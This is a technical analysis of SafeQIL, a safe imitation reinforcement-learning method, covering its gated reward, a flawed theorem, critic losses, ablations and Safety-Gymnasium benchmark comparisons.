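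The same difference appears at the fork. Addition keeps the trajectory-level score's threshold, so the detour ranks first only when φ at the middle state is below about 0.018. Under the gate, the shortcut is worth 8 + 4φ + (1 − φ) log φ, so the detour ranks first only when φ is below about 0.25. An agent that estimates a 10% chance that the middle state is safe would therefore take the shortcut under addition and the detour under the gate.

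The gate also copes better with a change in the scale of the rewards. If every task reward at the fork is larger, the order reverses at the following values of φ:

| Task rewards | Adding log φ | SafeQIL's gate |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 10 times larger | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.064 |
| 100 times larger | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.011 |

With rewards ten times larger, no realistic classifier output would give the detour the higher additive score. The full formula of Anwar and colleagues has the same sensitivity because it multiplies the reward by a parameter β, which describes how consistently the expert maximises reward. Raising β from 1 to 10 has the same effect as the change shown in the second row.

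The result is different when doubts are small. Over 1,000 steps at φ = 0.99, the gate's penalties total only 0.1, compared with 10 under addition, but the gate also removes 1% of the task reward, which is another 30 points for a robot that earns 3,000.

The gate gives a step a lower score than addition does whenever the step's task reward is above 1, but it can give a higher one when the reward is smaller. On the Goal task from Safety-Gymnasium, one of the four on which Papadopoulos and Vouros test SafeQIL, plain SAC earned about 27 points per 1,000-step episode, or less than 0.03 per step. At a reward of 0.03, the gate gives the higher score unless φ is below about 0.006. With that reward, a step at φ = 0.5 scores −0.33 under the gate and −0.66 under addition. Both penalties are many times larger than the reward, so on this task reward would rarely make up for a doubtful step unless it came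 in a large bonus.

### Rewards on the far side of a hazard

The result at the fork depends on when the shortcut gives its reward. Suppose its three steps earn 4, 0 and 8 instead of 4 each. The total is still 12, but the agent now earns nothing in the doubtful state, so the gate has no task reward to shrink and only the penalty (1 − φ) log φ lowers the shortcut's score. The ranking then reverses at a φ of about 0.017, slightly lower than under addition.

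SafeQIL's gate thus protects against rewards inside a hazard much better than against rewards beyond it. If the whole gain lies beyond the hazard, a single doubtful step cancels it only when φ is as low as roughly e^(−gain), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a gain of 20. Longer crossings are easier to deter, since twenty steps at φ = 0.1 subtract about 41 points. CPQ's gate acts on the future value instead, so it would also remove the 8 on the last step.

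Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, also look ahead, but they need to observe costs. They multiply each reward by a weight that depends on C, the cost so far in the episode plus a critic's forecast of the cost to come. With a limit d, the weight is

(1 − b^(C − d)) × b^d / (b^d − 1)

where b is a constant above 1. The weight is 1 when C is 0 and falls to 0 when C reaches the limit. In their example, with b = 3 and a limit of 25, it is still 0.67 at a cost of 24, then drops to −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. An agent that goes over the limit therefore loses more the more task reward it collects. This works only for positive rewards. A reward of −1 with a weight of −2 becomes +2, so the agent would gain from exceeding the limit.

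### Can a large enough reward always win?

At any φ above zero, a large enough task reward can outweigh the doubt about safety. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves a similar result for gates that multiply the whole value of a harmful action instead of one step's reward. In the paper's small simulated world, an agent can bring water to people who ask for it or earn reward from its own task. With a gate of 0.5, a one-off reward of more than 36 makes it worth leaving someone thirsty. That threshold rises to 3,391 with a gate of 0.01 and to about 34 million with a gate of one in a million.

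A fixed penalty has the same weakness if values can grow without limit. But Balogh shows that if all action values lie between −M and M, a penalty above 2M always keeps a forbidden action from ranking first. This agrees with the penalty thresholds for bounded rewards. SafeQIL's penalty can exceed any bound as φ approaches 0, but the designer doesn't choose its size directly, because it depends on how confident the classifier becomes.

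Balogh's own solution is a veto that limits the choice to permitted actions whenever there are any. The paper also describes a single score that gives the same ranking. An S-shaped function maps each action's value to between 0 and 1, and the score adds 1 if the action is permitted. Permitted actions therefore score between 1 and 2 and forbidden ones between 0 and 1, so no reward can lift a forbidden action above a permitted one. This puts safety strictly first in a single number, at least for an agent that always takes the top-ranked action. A soft policy would need a low temperature to choose permitted actions reliably, because the scores are close together. At a temperature of α = 1, it would choose a forbidden action worth 50 over a permitted one worth 5 about 27% of the time.

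Both solutions need a yes-or-no label for each action. SafeQIL has only φ, which would need a threshold to become a label. With a threshold of 0.5, a small error could move a state's φ from 0.51 to 0.49 and forbid every action that leads there. SafeQIL's smooth gate avoids this sudden change but gives up the strict priority.

### Why the safety reward is never positive

Imitation learning researchers had already studied log φ as a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compares it with another common choice, −log(1 − φ), which is always positive. In the paper's example, an expert walks from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Under the positive reward, with γ = 0.99 and the paper's discriminator values, the expert's route scores about 1.8. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing scores about 2.4, because it collects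 the reward for the first step twice. A positive safety reward could likewise lead SafeQIL's agent to linger in familiar places. With log φ, a perfectly familiar state adds nothing to the task reward.

A reward that is always negative causes the opposite problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes "termination bias", in which an agent ends the episode as soon as possible to stop losing points. In its experiments, an imitation learner with this reward failed to learn the task when an episode could end in several ways.

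SafeQIL's agent also earns task reward, which weakens the bias, but the bias could still appear far from the demonstrations. Suppose the agent needs five steps at φ = 0.1 to reach a familiar state and earns no task reward on the way. It loses 10.4 points by going back, but only 2.1 by crashing on the next step and ending the episode. Going back is better only if the agent can earn more than 8.3 points afterwards. A designer could reduce the problem by penalising crashes, but SafeQIL is meant for settings where nobody has defined what counts as a crash. Kostrikov and colleagues instead learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that the discriminator can estimate whether the expert would have ended it there.

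### When the task reward is negative

Papadopoulos and Vouros assume that the safety reward in a state is never higher than the task reward. This holds, for example, when task rewards are zero or more and safety rewards are zero or less. They say the assumption involves no loss of generality.

The assumption fails on the benchmark SafeQIL uses. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page defines the reward for each step as the reduction in the agent's distance to the goal, multiplied by a constant. The reward is therefore negative whenever the agent moves away from the goal, which it may have to do to get around a hazard. In a fully familiar state, φ = 1 and the safety reward is 0, so the task reward for a step away from the goal is lower than the safety reward.

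When the task reward is negative, the gate shrinks the loss. A step with a task reward of −0.5 scores −0.5 in a fully familiar state and −0.46 at φ = 0.9, so the less familiar state scores slightly higher. Under addition, the score at φ = 0.9 would be −0.61, and the familiar state would correctly score higher. The error is probably small on the Goal task, where most steps earn or lose only a few hundredths of a point. It would matter more on a task that subtracts a point for every step until the agent finishes.

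Adding a constant to every task reward would make them all positive, but it would also change what the agent prefers. If the designer adds 1, the agent gains an extra 1 for each step at φ = 1 but only 0.1 for each step at φ = 0.1. Over 100 steps, staying in familiar states at φ = 1 gains 90 points over staying at φ = 0.1. The size of the constant therefore also affects how cautious the agent is.

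### The theorem and a counterexample

Papadopoulos and Vouros want state-action pairs known to be safe to have the highest promise. They state a theorem to this effect for a gate that is always 0 or 1. If the safety reward is never positive, then for any policy π and any undemonstrated pair (s, a),

Q^π(s, a) ≤ min Q^π_d(s_d, a_d)

where π_d is the demonstrator's policy and the minimum is over demonstrated pairs. The text below the formula adds that the states s_d are the closest ones to s that the agent can reach later. The formula itself doesn't include this condition.

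Without the condition, the theorem is false. Suppose a demonstrated path has ten steps with a reward of 1 each and no discounting, so the Q-values along it fall from 10 to 1. If the agent is in an undemonstrated state one step from the start of the path, with a penalty of −1, and it steps onto the path and follows it, its Q-value is −1 + 10 = 9. This is far above the path's minimum of 1, at the last step.

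The error is in the last line of the proof. Papadopoulos and Vouros first bound the undemonstrated value by the smallest demonstrated reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the example, this gives 1 + 10 = 11, which is a valid upper bound on the undemonstrated value of 9. They then claim that this sum is no greater than the smallest demonstrated Q-value, but in the example that Q-value is only 1.

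The claim holds in this case if it is restricted to the nearest reachable demonstrated state, since 9 is below the 10 at the start of the path. It also holds in similar cases when outcomes are certain. Suppose the agent spends k steps in undemonstrated states, earning no positive reward, and then reaches a demonstrated pair worth V to the demonstrator. If it can do no better than the demonstrator from there, its Q-value is at most γ^k V, which is at most V as long as V isn't negative. If it never reaches a demonstrated state, its Q-value is at most 0.

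"Nearest" here has to mean the demonstrated state that the agent reaches first, because a state that merely looks similar may lie on the other side of a wall. When outcomes are random, the minimum value of the states the agent might reach can be too low to be an upper bound. For example, if an action gives a reward of −1 and leads with equal probability to demonstrated states worth 10 and 2, its value is −1 + 6 = 5, which is above the minimum of 2. The average, 6, is a valid bound.

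### What the proof assumes about the demonstrator

The proof also assumes that no policy can outperform the demonstrator from a demonstrated state. Plain SAC earned more task reward than the human demonstrator on three of the four test tasks, including 27 points to the demonstrator's 11 on the Goal task. This alone doesn't refute the assumption, because SAC broke the safety rules and may have earned much of its reward in states where the blended reward would have given it only a penalty.

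But an agent can also outperform a demonstrator while staying within demonstrated behavior. Suppose two demonstrations pass through the same junction, where one driver takes a road worth 5 and the other takes a road worth 8. A learner that always takes the better road gets 8 from the junction, where the first driver got 5. From an undemonstrated state one step before the junction, with a penalty of −1, the learner's value is 7. This is still higher than the first driver's 5, even though the learner takes only demonstrated actions from the junction onward.

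The gate depends only on the state, so it also allows new actions in familiar states. Suppose an undemonstrated action at the start of the ten-step path earns 3 and leads to the second state. Its value is 3 + 9 = 12, more than the demonstrated action's 10. The theorem as stated applies to this state-action pair, but the proof covers only undemonstrated states. Papadopoulos and Vouros want SafeQIL to keep improving through its own experience in familiar states, but if it does, it breaks the assumption the theorem needs.

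The guarantee also fails when the gate is between 0 and 1, as Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge. Suppose the state just outside the path has φ = 0.5 and a task reward of 20. The step there is worth 10 − 0.35 = 9.65, so going through that state to the start of the path is worth 19.65. Because SafeQIL's φ is always a probability, the blended reward alone can't ensure that undemonstrated states score lower than demonstrated ones, so SafeQIL has to impose that ordering separately.

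### The constrained objective

To do this, Papadopoulos and Vouros start from the soft policy, which at a temperature of 1 chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). They treat the likelihood of a demonstrated trajectory as proportional to the product of exp(Q) over its steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the objective

maximise Σ Q(s, a) over all demonstrated steps

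subject to Q(s, a) ⪯ min Q(s′, a′) for every action a in an undemonstrated state s

where the minimum is again over demonstrated pairs. The constraint applies only to undemonstrated states, so it leaves new actions in familiar states alone. The symbol ⪯ means that the inequality should hold in expectation, given the policy, the environment and the estimate of each state's safety. Individual undemonstrated pairs may still score above the minimum.

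The sum of Q-values differs from the log-likelihood of the demonstrations because it leaves out a term, V(s). The log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions in that state. At the fork, adding 100 to the reward values of both routes raises the objective by 100 for every demonstration of the detour, but a soft policy still takes the detour only 1.8% of the time. The Bellman equation has to prevent this inflation by tying each Q-value to the rewards that follow.

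The constraint compares values across states, but a policy chooses among actions in one state, so the constraint affects the agent's choices in familiar states indirectly. If an action leads from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one, a lower value in the unfamiliar state reduces the action's value through the Bellman equation. An action that stays in familiar states then ranks higher, unless the task reward for leaving makes up the difference.

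Taken literally, the minimum would also undermine recovery. Suppose that, from the state beside the ten-step path, one action leads to the start, which is worth 10, and another leads to the sixth state, which is worth 5. The actions are then worth 9 and 4. Capping both at the global minimum of 1 would make them equal, so the agent could no longer choose the better way back. Capping each action at the value of the demonstrated state it reaches would leave both values unchanged. SafeQIL's training algorithm uses a local cap, but takes it from a demonstrated state matched to the agent's present state, whether or not the agent can reach that demonstrated state.

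## How is the blended Q-function trained, and what does each part do?

SafeQIL trains its critics on two sets of data. The first contains demonstrations, with 40 episodes for each task in which a person steered a simulated robot from a keyboard without breaking a safety rule. Papadopoulos and Vouros published these recordings as *Human-Generated Demonstrations for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The dataset's description lists the robot's physical state, a camera image, the action, the task reward and an end-of-episode flag for every step, but no cost. The second set, the replay buffer, contains the agent's own experience (rollouts). It has room for a million steps, as many as the agent takes in training, so SafeQIL never discards any.

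### One update, step by step

After a warm-up of 10,000 steps, SafeQIL makes one update for every step the agent takes:

1. Draw 256 rollout steps and 256 demonstrated steps at random.
2. For each rollout state, find a matching demonstrated state. Look up the task reward the demonstrator received there, and the state and action that came next.
3. For each rollout step, sample the action that the current policy would take next.
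4. Update the discriminator φ.
5. Update the critics, using four losses.
6. Update the policy, the temperature α and the target critics.

SafeQIL has two critics, as SAC usually does, and each has a slowly updated copy called a target critic. When an update uses the value of the next step, SafeQIL takes the lower of the two target critics' estimates. This offsets the agent's tendency to pick actions whose value a critic overestimates.

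The buffer stores only the task reward. SafeQIL computes the safety reward from the current φ each time it samples a step, so the safety reward for an early step can rise or fall later in training. This keeps old experience usable, but the critics have to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

SafeQIL uses SAC's standard policy update. Unlike SCOPIL, it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the demonstrator's actions, so the demonstrations affect the policy only through φ and the critics.

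### What the discriminator learns

The discriminator's loss rewards outputs near 1 for demonstrated states and near 0 for rollout states. Leaving aside a smoothing term, the loss is lowest when

φ(s) = d(s) / (d(s) + b(s))

where d(s) is how often state s appears among the demonstrated steps and b(s) is how often it appears among the rollouts. A state that makes up 3% of the demonstrations and 1% of the rollouts gets φ = 0.75. If the agent visits a state exactly as often as the demonstrator did, φ is 0.5.

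An agent that had always behaved like the demonstrator would therefore have φ = 0.5 even in perfectly safe states, and its blended reward there would be half the task reward, minus 0.35. In practice, φ in demonstrated states is probably higher, because the buffer also contains the agent's early exploration, which lowers b(s) for the states the demonstrator visited.

The smoothing term, called a gradient penalty, stops φ from changing too abruptly. It penalises the discriminator when the slope of φ differs from 1 at random points between a demonstrated state and a rollout state. Without it, a discriminator that could perfectly separate demonstrated states from rollout states might give every rollout state a φ of one in a million, making log φ −13.8 at every step. The weight on the smoothing term therefore indirectly controls the size of the safety penalty.

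This may be why Papadopoulos and Vouros found that weight to be SafeQIL's most critical setting. They tried values from 0.0001 to 0.05 and chose one for each task. They tuned SafeQIL for its trade-off between reward and cost, so they had to measure the true cost, which the agent never received.

### The four critic losses

Each critic loss compares the critic's current estimate Q with a target. In the formulas, "next" is the discounted value of the next step according to the target critics. Three of the losses apply to rollout steps:

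- SAC loss: φ × (Q − [r_d + next + entropy bonus])²
- penalty loss: (1 − φ) × (Q − [log φ + next])²
- cap loss: (1 − φ) × (max(Q, cap) − cap)²

The SAC loss trains the Q-function on the task reward and has the most weight in familiar states. The penalty loss has the most weight in unfamiliar states and replaces the task reward with the safety reward, log φ. The cap loss is zero unless Q exceeds a cap, which is the task reward at the matched demonstrated step plus the discounted value of the demonstrator's next step.

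The demonstration loss applies to the 256 demonstrated steps:

- demonstration loss: (Q − [r_d + next])²

Here "next" is the value of the action the demonstrator took next, so the critic learns the return the demonstrator went on to receive. The loss has no factor of φ, and demonstrated steps receive their full task reward whatever the discriminator outputs for them.

Papadopoulos and Vouros added this loss after preliminary experiments, drawing on earlier work on Q-learning from demonstrations. In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) describe adding outside data as common practice in robot learning and say demonstrations are often crucial when rewards are rare and hard to find. Unlike conservative Q-learning, Papadopoulos and Vouros's loss doesn't lower the values of actions the demonstrator didn't take, so an untried action can still rank above the demonstrated one until the agent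 tries it and the other losses correct its value.

Papadopoulos and Vouros say that SafeQIL can reduce to SAC if every state is familiar. At φ = 1, the penalty and cap losses vanish, but the demonstration loss remains. A trained discriminator also wouldn't give φ = 1 to a state that the agent often visits, because it learns to output 0 for rollouts.

### Without the cap, the losses give the blended reward

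Suppose a rollout step has φ = 0.2, a task reward of 3 and a discounted next value of 19.8. If we ignore the entropy bonus, the SAC loss has a target of 3 + 19.8 = 22.8. The penalty loss has a target of −1.6 + 19.8 = 18.2.

A weighted sum of two squared errors is lowest at the weighted average of their targets, which is 0.2 × 22.8 + 0.8 × 18.2 = 19.1. In general, the best Q-value is

φ × r_d + (1 − φ) × log φ + next

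The first two terms are the blended reward. Splitting this reward into two losses therefore gives the same Q-value as putting it directly into the Bellman equation.

The entropy bonus appears in the SAC loss but not in the penalty loss, so it is also weighted by φ. As a small side effect, the agent gets less credit for varying its actions in unfamiliar states.

### Why the cap is soft

Suppose the matched demonstrator received a reward of 2.1 and the next demonstrated step is worth 10. With γ = 0.99, the cap is 2.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 12, well below the uncapped Q-value of 19.1.

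A strict cap would reduce the Q-value to 12. The cap loss is only one of three terms, however, and the other two still favour 19.1. The sum of all three is lowest at

(0.2 × 22.8 + 0.8 × 18.2 + 0.8 × 12) / (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 15.95

The Q-value remains almost 4 points above the cap. By the same calculation, the cap loss divides the excess by 2 − φ for any φ. About half the excess remains when φ is close to 0, two-thirds when φ = 0.5, and about 91% when φ = 0.9. The cap loss therefore never removes more than half of the excess in a single state, however unfamiliar the state is.

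The effect of the cap loss can build up over several states. Suppose the agent has to cross three states in a row with the same φ, task reward and cap as this one. The critic's values for the first, second and third states are 12.5, 13.7 and 15.95, compared with 17.4, 18.2 and 19.1 without the cap loss. The value at the start of a long run of unfamiliar states therefore ends up close to the cap, while the value of a single unfamiliar state can stay far above it.

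A designer could make the cap stricter by giving its loss more weight. With ten times the weight, the Q-value in the example would be 12.8 instead of 15.95. But a soft cap keeps actions in order. In the earlier example, one way back beside the ten-step path was worth 9 and another 4, and a strict cap of 1 would have made them equal. With φ close to 0, the soft cap gives them values of 5 and 2.5, so the better one still ranks first.

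But the gap between them has shrunk from 5 to 2.5. For a soft policy, this has the same effect as doubling the temperature, so the agent picks the worse way back more often. The cap is meant to make unfamiliar states less attractive, but it can also make the agent less reliable at leaving them.

On some tasks, the cap may rarely matter. The demonstrator earned about 11.4 points per episode on the Goal task, or 0.011 per step over 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, that gives an average discounted return of about 1.1, which is roughly the usual size of the cap. An agent that earned reward as fast as plain SAC would have a value of about 2.7. Five steps at φ = 0.5 would lower that value by roughly 1.8, enough to bring it below the cap even without the cap loss. The cap would matter more just before a large reward, such as the bonus for reaching a goal.

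### Which demonstrated state is the match?

Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the match as the "closest" demonstrated state, but both the long and the published versions of their paper define it as the one that minimises cosine similarity to the agent's state. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers. It ranges from 1 when they point in the same direction to −1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising it selects the demonstrated state least like the agent's.

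For example, suppose the agent's state is (1, 0) and the demonstrated states are (0.9, 0.1) and (−1, 0). Their similarities to the agent's state are 0.99 and −1, so the printed rule picks (−1, 0).

This may be a slip, since many programs use cosine distance (1 minus the similarity), and minimising that does give the closest state. Other formulas in the paper also appear to contain errors. The final version of the demonstration loss lacks its square, so minimising it would push the values of demonstrated actions down without limit. With the listed setting of 0.005, the formula for the target critics would replace 99.5% of each copy at every update, whereas SAC normally replaces 0.5%.

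However, the sentence introducing the matching rule also says that it "minimizes" similarity, so the experiments may have used the rule as printed. Anyone reproducing SafeQIL should check the rule in the public code.

The corrected rule still has a weakness, because cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the state vectors. Suppose a state records the distances to two obstacles. The state of a robot 0.2 m from one and 0.4 m from the other has a similarity of 1 to the state of a robot 2 m and 4 m away, although only the first robot is about to hit something. The cap for the first robot could then come from a demonstrator who was far from both obstacles.

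In their conclusions, Papadopoulos and Vouros say the simple matching rule is a limitation because it can make SafeQIL too cautious or not cautious enough. A match with a low value would lower the value of every promising action in the state, including safe ones, and if the match had a very high value, the cap would have no effect. They propose learning a representation of states in which distance reflects what matters for the task.

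### What happens when one part is missing

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the parts with an ablation, which removes one part at a time and retrains the agent. They used the Goal task, where a robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
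| Full method | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 |
| No cap loss | 4.34 ± 4.41 | 29.02 ± 14.03 |
| No state matching | 3.74 ± 2.52 | 30.25 ± 19.10 |
| Cap made an equality | −10.62 ± 7.81 | 15.47 ± 8.67 |
| No penalty loss | 1.07 ± 0.91 | 44.99 ± 4.95 |
| No demonstration loss | −3.71 ± 1.00 | 8.41 ± 3.76 |
| No SAC loss | 2.67 ± 1.78 | 15.42 ± 13.81 |

Removing the demonstration loss had the clearest effect. Cost fell by about 26 and reward by 9, both large changes compared with the variation between runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that without this loss to guide its early exploration, the agent learns only to avoid risk.

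Another reason may be that the penalties are much larger than the rewards. On this task, the agent trained with the full method earns only about 0.005 points per step, but loses about a third of a point for a step at φ = 0.5. The demonstration loss is the only loss that always counts task reward in full, so without it the penalties may outweigh everything else.

The SAC loss also seems to push the agent towards reward. Removing it roughly halved both reward and cost, although the cost varied a lot between runs. Without this loss, the agent learns nothing from the task rewards it earns itself. It also receives the full penalty log φ on every rollout step, which at φ = 0.5 is −0.69 instead of −0.35. The agent still averaged a positive reward, and any knowledge of the task must have come from the demonstrations.

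The penalty loss makes the agent more cautious, as intended. Removing it raised cost to 45, close to the 49 of plain SAC. Removing it also lowered reward, which is surprising because the penalty loss is supposed to trade reward for safety.

A likely explanation is that the penalty loss also carries values back through unfamiliar states. Its target includes the value of the next step, which is how the critic learns that an action leads back to familiar states. In a state with φ = 0.05, the SAC loss has a weight of only 0.05, and the cap loss can lower a value but carries no information about later steps. Removing the penalty loss therefore leaves the critic with little information about unfamiliar states. An experiment that set log φ to zero but kept the next value in the target would separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of carrying values back.

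### Why an upper limit works better than a target

Removing the maximum from the cap loss turns the cap into an equality, so the loss also raises values below the cap. For example, if an unfamiliar state has a blended value of −20, a cap of 12 and a φ close to 0, the altered loss raises its value to −4. A dangerous state then looks much less bad than it is, and the differences between states shrink. Papadopoulos and Vouros similarly attribute the collapse in reward to a critic that cannot distinguish safer rollout states from less safe ones.

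This version's cost of 15 is less than half the full method's, but its negative reward suggests that it hadn't learned to do the task safely. On the Goal task, a negative total means that the robot mostly drove away from the goal, so it may have had few violations because it had left the area with the hazards.

### Does the cap lower cost?

The version without the cap loss tests whether the blended reward and the demonstration loss are enough by themselves. Its average cost was 29.02, about 5 points lower than the full method's.

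That difference is too uncertain to show that the cap raises cost, and the experiment gives no evidence that the cap lowers it either. With three runs of each version and spreads of 2.71 and 14.03, the 95% confidence interval for the cap's effect ranges from a reduction of about 28 points to an increase of about 38. The interval for the penalty loss ranges from a reduction of about 21 points to almost no reduction.

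Papadopoulos and Vouros claim that the cap makes safety more consistent. The full method's cost varied much less between runs than the cost of the version without the cap loss. Cost also varied much less when they kept the cap but chose the demonstrated step without regard to similarity. A method that reliably has a cost of 34 may be preferable to one that averages 29 but sometimes does far worse.

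Three runs are also very few for estimating a spread, since one unusual run can account for most of it. If costs are normally distributed and the cap has no effect on their spread, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. For the version without state matching, the figure is about 4%. These results are suggestive, but they come from one task, and we can't tell from them whether the full method used the most similar state or the least similar one.

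Papadopoulos and Vouros also retuned the weight on the discriminator's smoothing term for the ablations, using 0.01 for the full method and 0.05 for the version without state matching. Retuning gives each version a fair chance, but it changes φ and therefore the size of the penalties. Part of the difference between two rows of the table may come from the discriminator as a result.

If the spreads in the table are accurate, detecting a true difference of 5.2 points in average cost with 80% probability would take about 60 runs of each version.

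## How much reward does the learned policy give up for how much safety?

The ablations compared SafeQIL with altered versions of itself on a single task. Papadopoulos and Vouros also compared it with other methods on four simulated robot tasks. On these, SafeQIL's average cost was 30% to 92% lower than plain SAC's, but it also earned less reward. It earned about half of SAC's reward on one task and a fifth on another, and its reward was negative on the other two.

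### The four tasks

The tasks come from *Safety-Gymnasium*, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present as a unified benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Three of the tasks originated in an older collection, Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Ray and colleagues expected researchers to start training agents directly in the real world, where an agent's mistakes can injure people.

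| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Moving towards a goal, with a bonus for reaching it | Entering any of 8 hazards |
| Circle | Moving fast around a large circle | Going outside four boundary walls |
| Button | Moving towards a target button, with a bonus for pressing it | Pressing one of 3 wrong buttons, touching one of 4 moving "gremlins" or entering one of 4 hazards |
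| Push | Moving towards a box and pushing it towards a goal, with a bonus when it arrives | Entering one of 4 hazards or touching one of 4 pillars |

On the first three tasks, the agent can keep earning reward until time runs out. An episode lasts 500 steps on Circle and 1,000 on the others. Papadopoulos and Vouros used the versions SafetyPointGoal1, SafetyPointCircle2, SafetyCarButton1 and SafetyCarPush2, where "Point" and "Car" are the types of robot and the final digit is the difficulty level.

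To produce the reported cost figures, the simulator must add cost for every step the robot spends outside the walls. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* page lists only the walls as a source of cost, and its *Geom* page gives a cost of 1 for crossing one outwards. But crossings alone can't explain plain SAC's cost of 392 in 500 steps, because a robot has to come back in before it can cross outwards again, which limits it to 250 outward crossings.

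The same documentation gives a formula for hazards in which cost grows as the robot gets closer to a hazard's centre. However, *engine.py*, the main source file of the older Safety Gym, sets each cost to either 0 or 1 per step by default. If Safety-Gymnasium works the same way, a cost of 34 on the Goal task means the robot spent about 34 of its 1,000 steps in hazards. It might have entered many hazards briefly or stayed in one for 34 steps.

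### The methods

Every method that learns from demonstrations received the same 40 human demonstrations for each task. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained each method with three random seeds and ran 40 test episodes after training.

ICRL and VICRL infer constraints from the demonstrations and then train a policy to obey them. SAC-GAIL (SAC with generative adversarial imitation learning) trains an agent to imitate the demonstrator. The agent's only reward comes from a discriminator, so it never receives the task reward. Plain SAC and plain PPO (proximal policy optimisation) maximise the task reward and ignore safety. ICRL and VICRL build on PPO.

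The table gives each method's average reward, followed by its average cost. ICRL appears twice because Papadopoulos and Vouros ran it once with the best settings from its own paper and once with the settings that worked best for VICRL.

| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 | −3.8 / 70 | −0.6 / 57 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.2 / 63 | 28.4 / 178 | 0.3 / 222 | 0.0 / 203 |
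| ICRL, VICRL's settings | −0.5 / 43 | 8.2 / 34 | −15.8 / 146 | 1.2 / 179 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63 | 26.3 / 5 | −14.1 / 35 | −9.1 / 56 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 45 | 11.9 / 34 | 0.1 / 98 | 0.8 / 88 |
| Plain SAC | 27.5 / 49 | 58.8 / 392 | 19.5 / 299 | 1.5 / 245 |
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

### Goal: safer per episode, but not per goal

SafeQIL had the lowest cost of the learned policies on the Goal task, 30% below plain SAC's. Its reward was 81% lower.

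By default, Safety Gym gives 1 point for each unit of distance moved toward the goal and 1 point for reaching it. If Safety-Gymnasium does the same, each goal in its three-by-three area is worth about 2.3 points on average. Plain SAC would then reach roughly 12 goals per episode, the human 5 and SafeQIL 2. SafeQIL's robot spent less time in hazards than plain SAC's, but it earned much less reward and incurred more cost for each point of it (6.5 units, compared with 1.8).

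VICRL, and ICRL with its own settings, had costs of about 63, higher than plain SAC's. Plain PPO's cost was close to this, at 57 or 61 depending on the settings, so both methods seem to have learned almost nothing about the hazards.

Papadopoulos and Vouros say that SafeQIL is the only method that became safer than SAC on this task while still earning a positive reward. In their table, SAC-GAIL also did both, with a cost of 45 and slightly more reward than SafeQIL. But its cost had a standard deviation of 18.6 across the three runs, so the small improvement over SAC's cost of 49 may be due to chance.

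### Circle: a clear success

On the Circle task, plain SAC spent 78% of its steps outside the walls. SafeQIL spent about 6% of its steps there and earned 46% of SAC's reward, slightly more than the human earned. SAC-GAIL spent a similar share of its steps outside the walls as SafeQIL but earned less than half of SafeQIL's reward, so learning from the task reward as well as the demonstrations seems to have helped.

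VICRL was even safer, earning almost the same reward as SafeQIL with a cost of only 5.5. Papadopoulos and Vouros rate it the best method on this task.

Circle may suit these methods because the safe area is the same in every episode. According to Safety-Gymnasium, only the robot's starting position and direction vary. On the other three tasks, the simulator also moves the objects, so 40 demonstrations cover a smaller share of the situations the robot will face.

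### Button and Push: low cost without doing the task

On the Button task, SafeQIL's average cost was 70, or 77% below plain SAC's, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 73. Since costs can't be negative, at least one of the three trained policies must have had an average cost of about 145 or more.

VICRL's cost was half of SafeQIL's, but its reward fell to −14. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page, the task uses the same step-by-step reward as the Goal task, based on the change in distance to the target. If the robot never reaches the button, these rewards add up to its starting distance minus its final distance. At 1 point per unit, a reward of −14 means that the robot finished about 14 units further away than it started. All the buttons and hazards lie within a square 3 units wide, so the robot must have driven far outside it, where there is nothing to hit and no button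 to press.

SafeQIL's reward of −3.8 suggests a milder version of the same behaviour. Papadopoulos and Vouros write that SafeQIL avoids VICRL's collapse, which is fair as a comparison, but their claim that it maintains "a performing policy" is hard to reconcile with a negative reward.

On the Push task, even plain SAC earned only 1.5 points, while the human earned 7.5. The robot earns reward just for approaching the box (see Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* page), so SAC had probably not learned to deliver it. The other learned policies earned even less. SafeQIL and VICRL had almost the same cost, 57 and 56, but VICRL's reward was −9. Papadopoulos and Vouros rate SAC-GAIL best on this task, with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 88.

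### SafeQIL against its main rivals

VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although the gap on Push was tiny. The paper's conclusion that SafeQIL consistently lowers cost compared with ICRL and VICRL is therefore true only of ICRL. VICRL was sometimes much safer than SafeQIL, but it failed to learn the hazards on one task and did not pursue the goal on two others.

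SAC-GAIL is the most informative comparison because it uses the same underlying algorithm as SafeQIL. SafeQIL had a lower average cost on all four tasks, but with only three runs each, none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. SAC-GAIL earned slightly more reward on three tasks, although it never received the task reward in training.

### The trade-off ratio

To choose the best method for each task, Papadopoulos and Vouros combine reward and cost into one number:

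ratio = percentage drop in cost / percentage drop in reward

The ratio is the percentage drop in cost divided by the percentage drop in reward, both relative to plain SAC. On the Goal task, SafeQIL reduced cost by 30.4% and reward by 80.8%, so its ratio is 0.38. A method with a higher cost than plain SAC counts as unsafe and gets no ratio.

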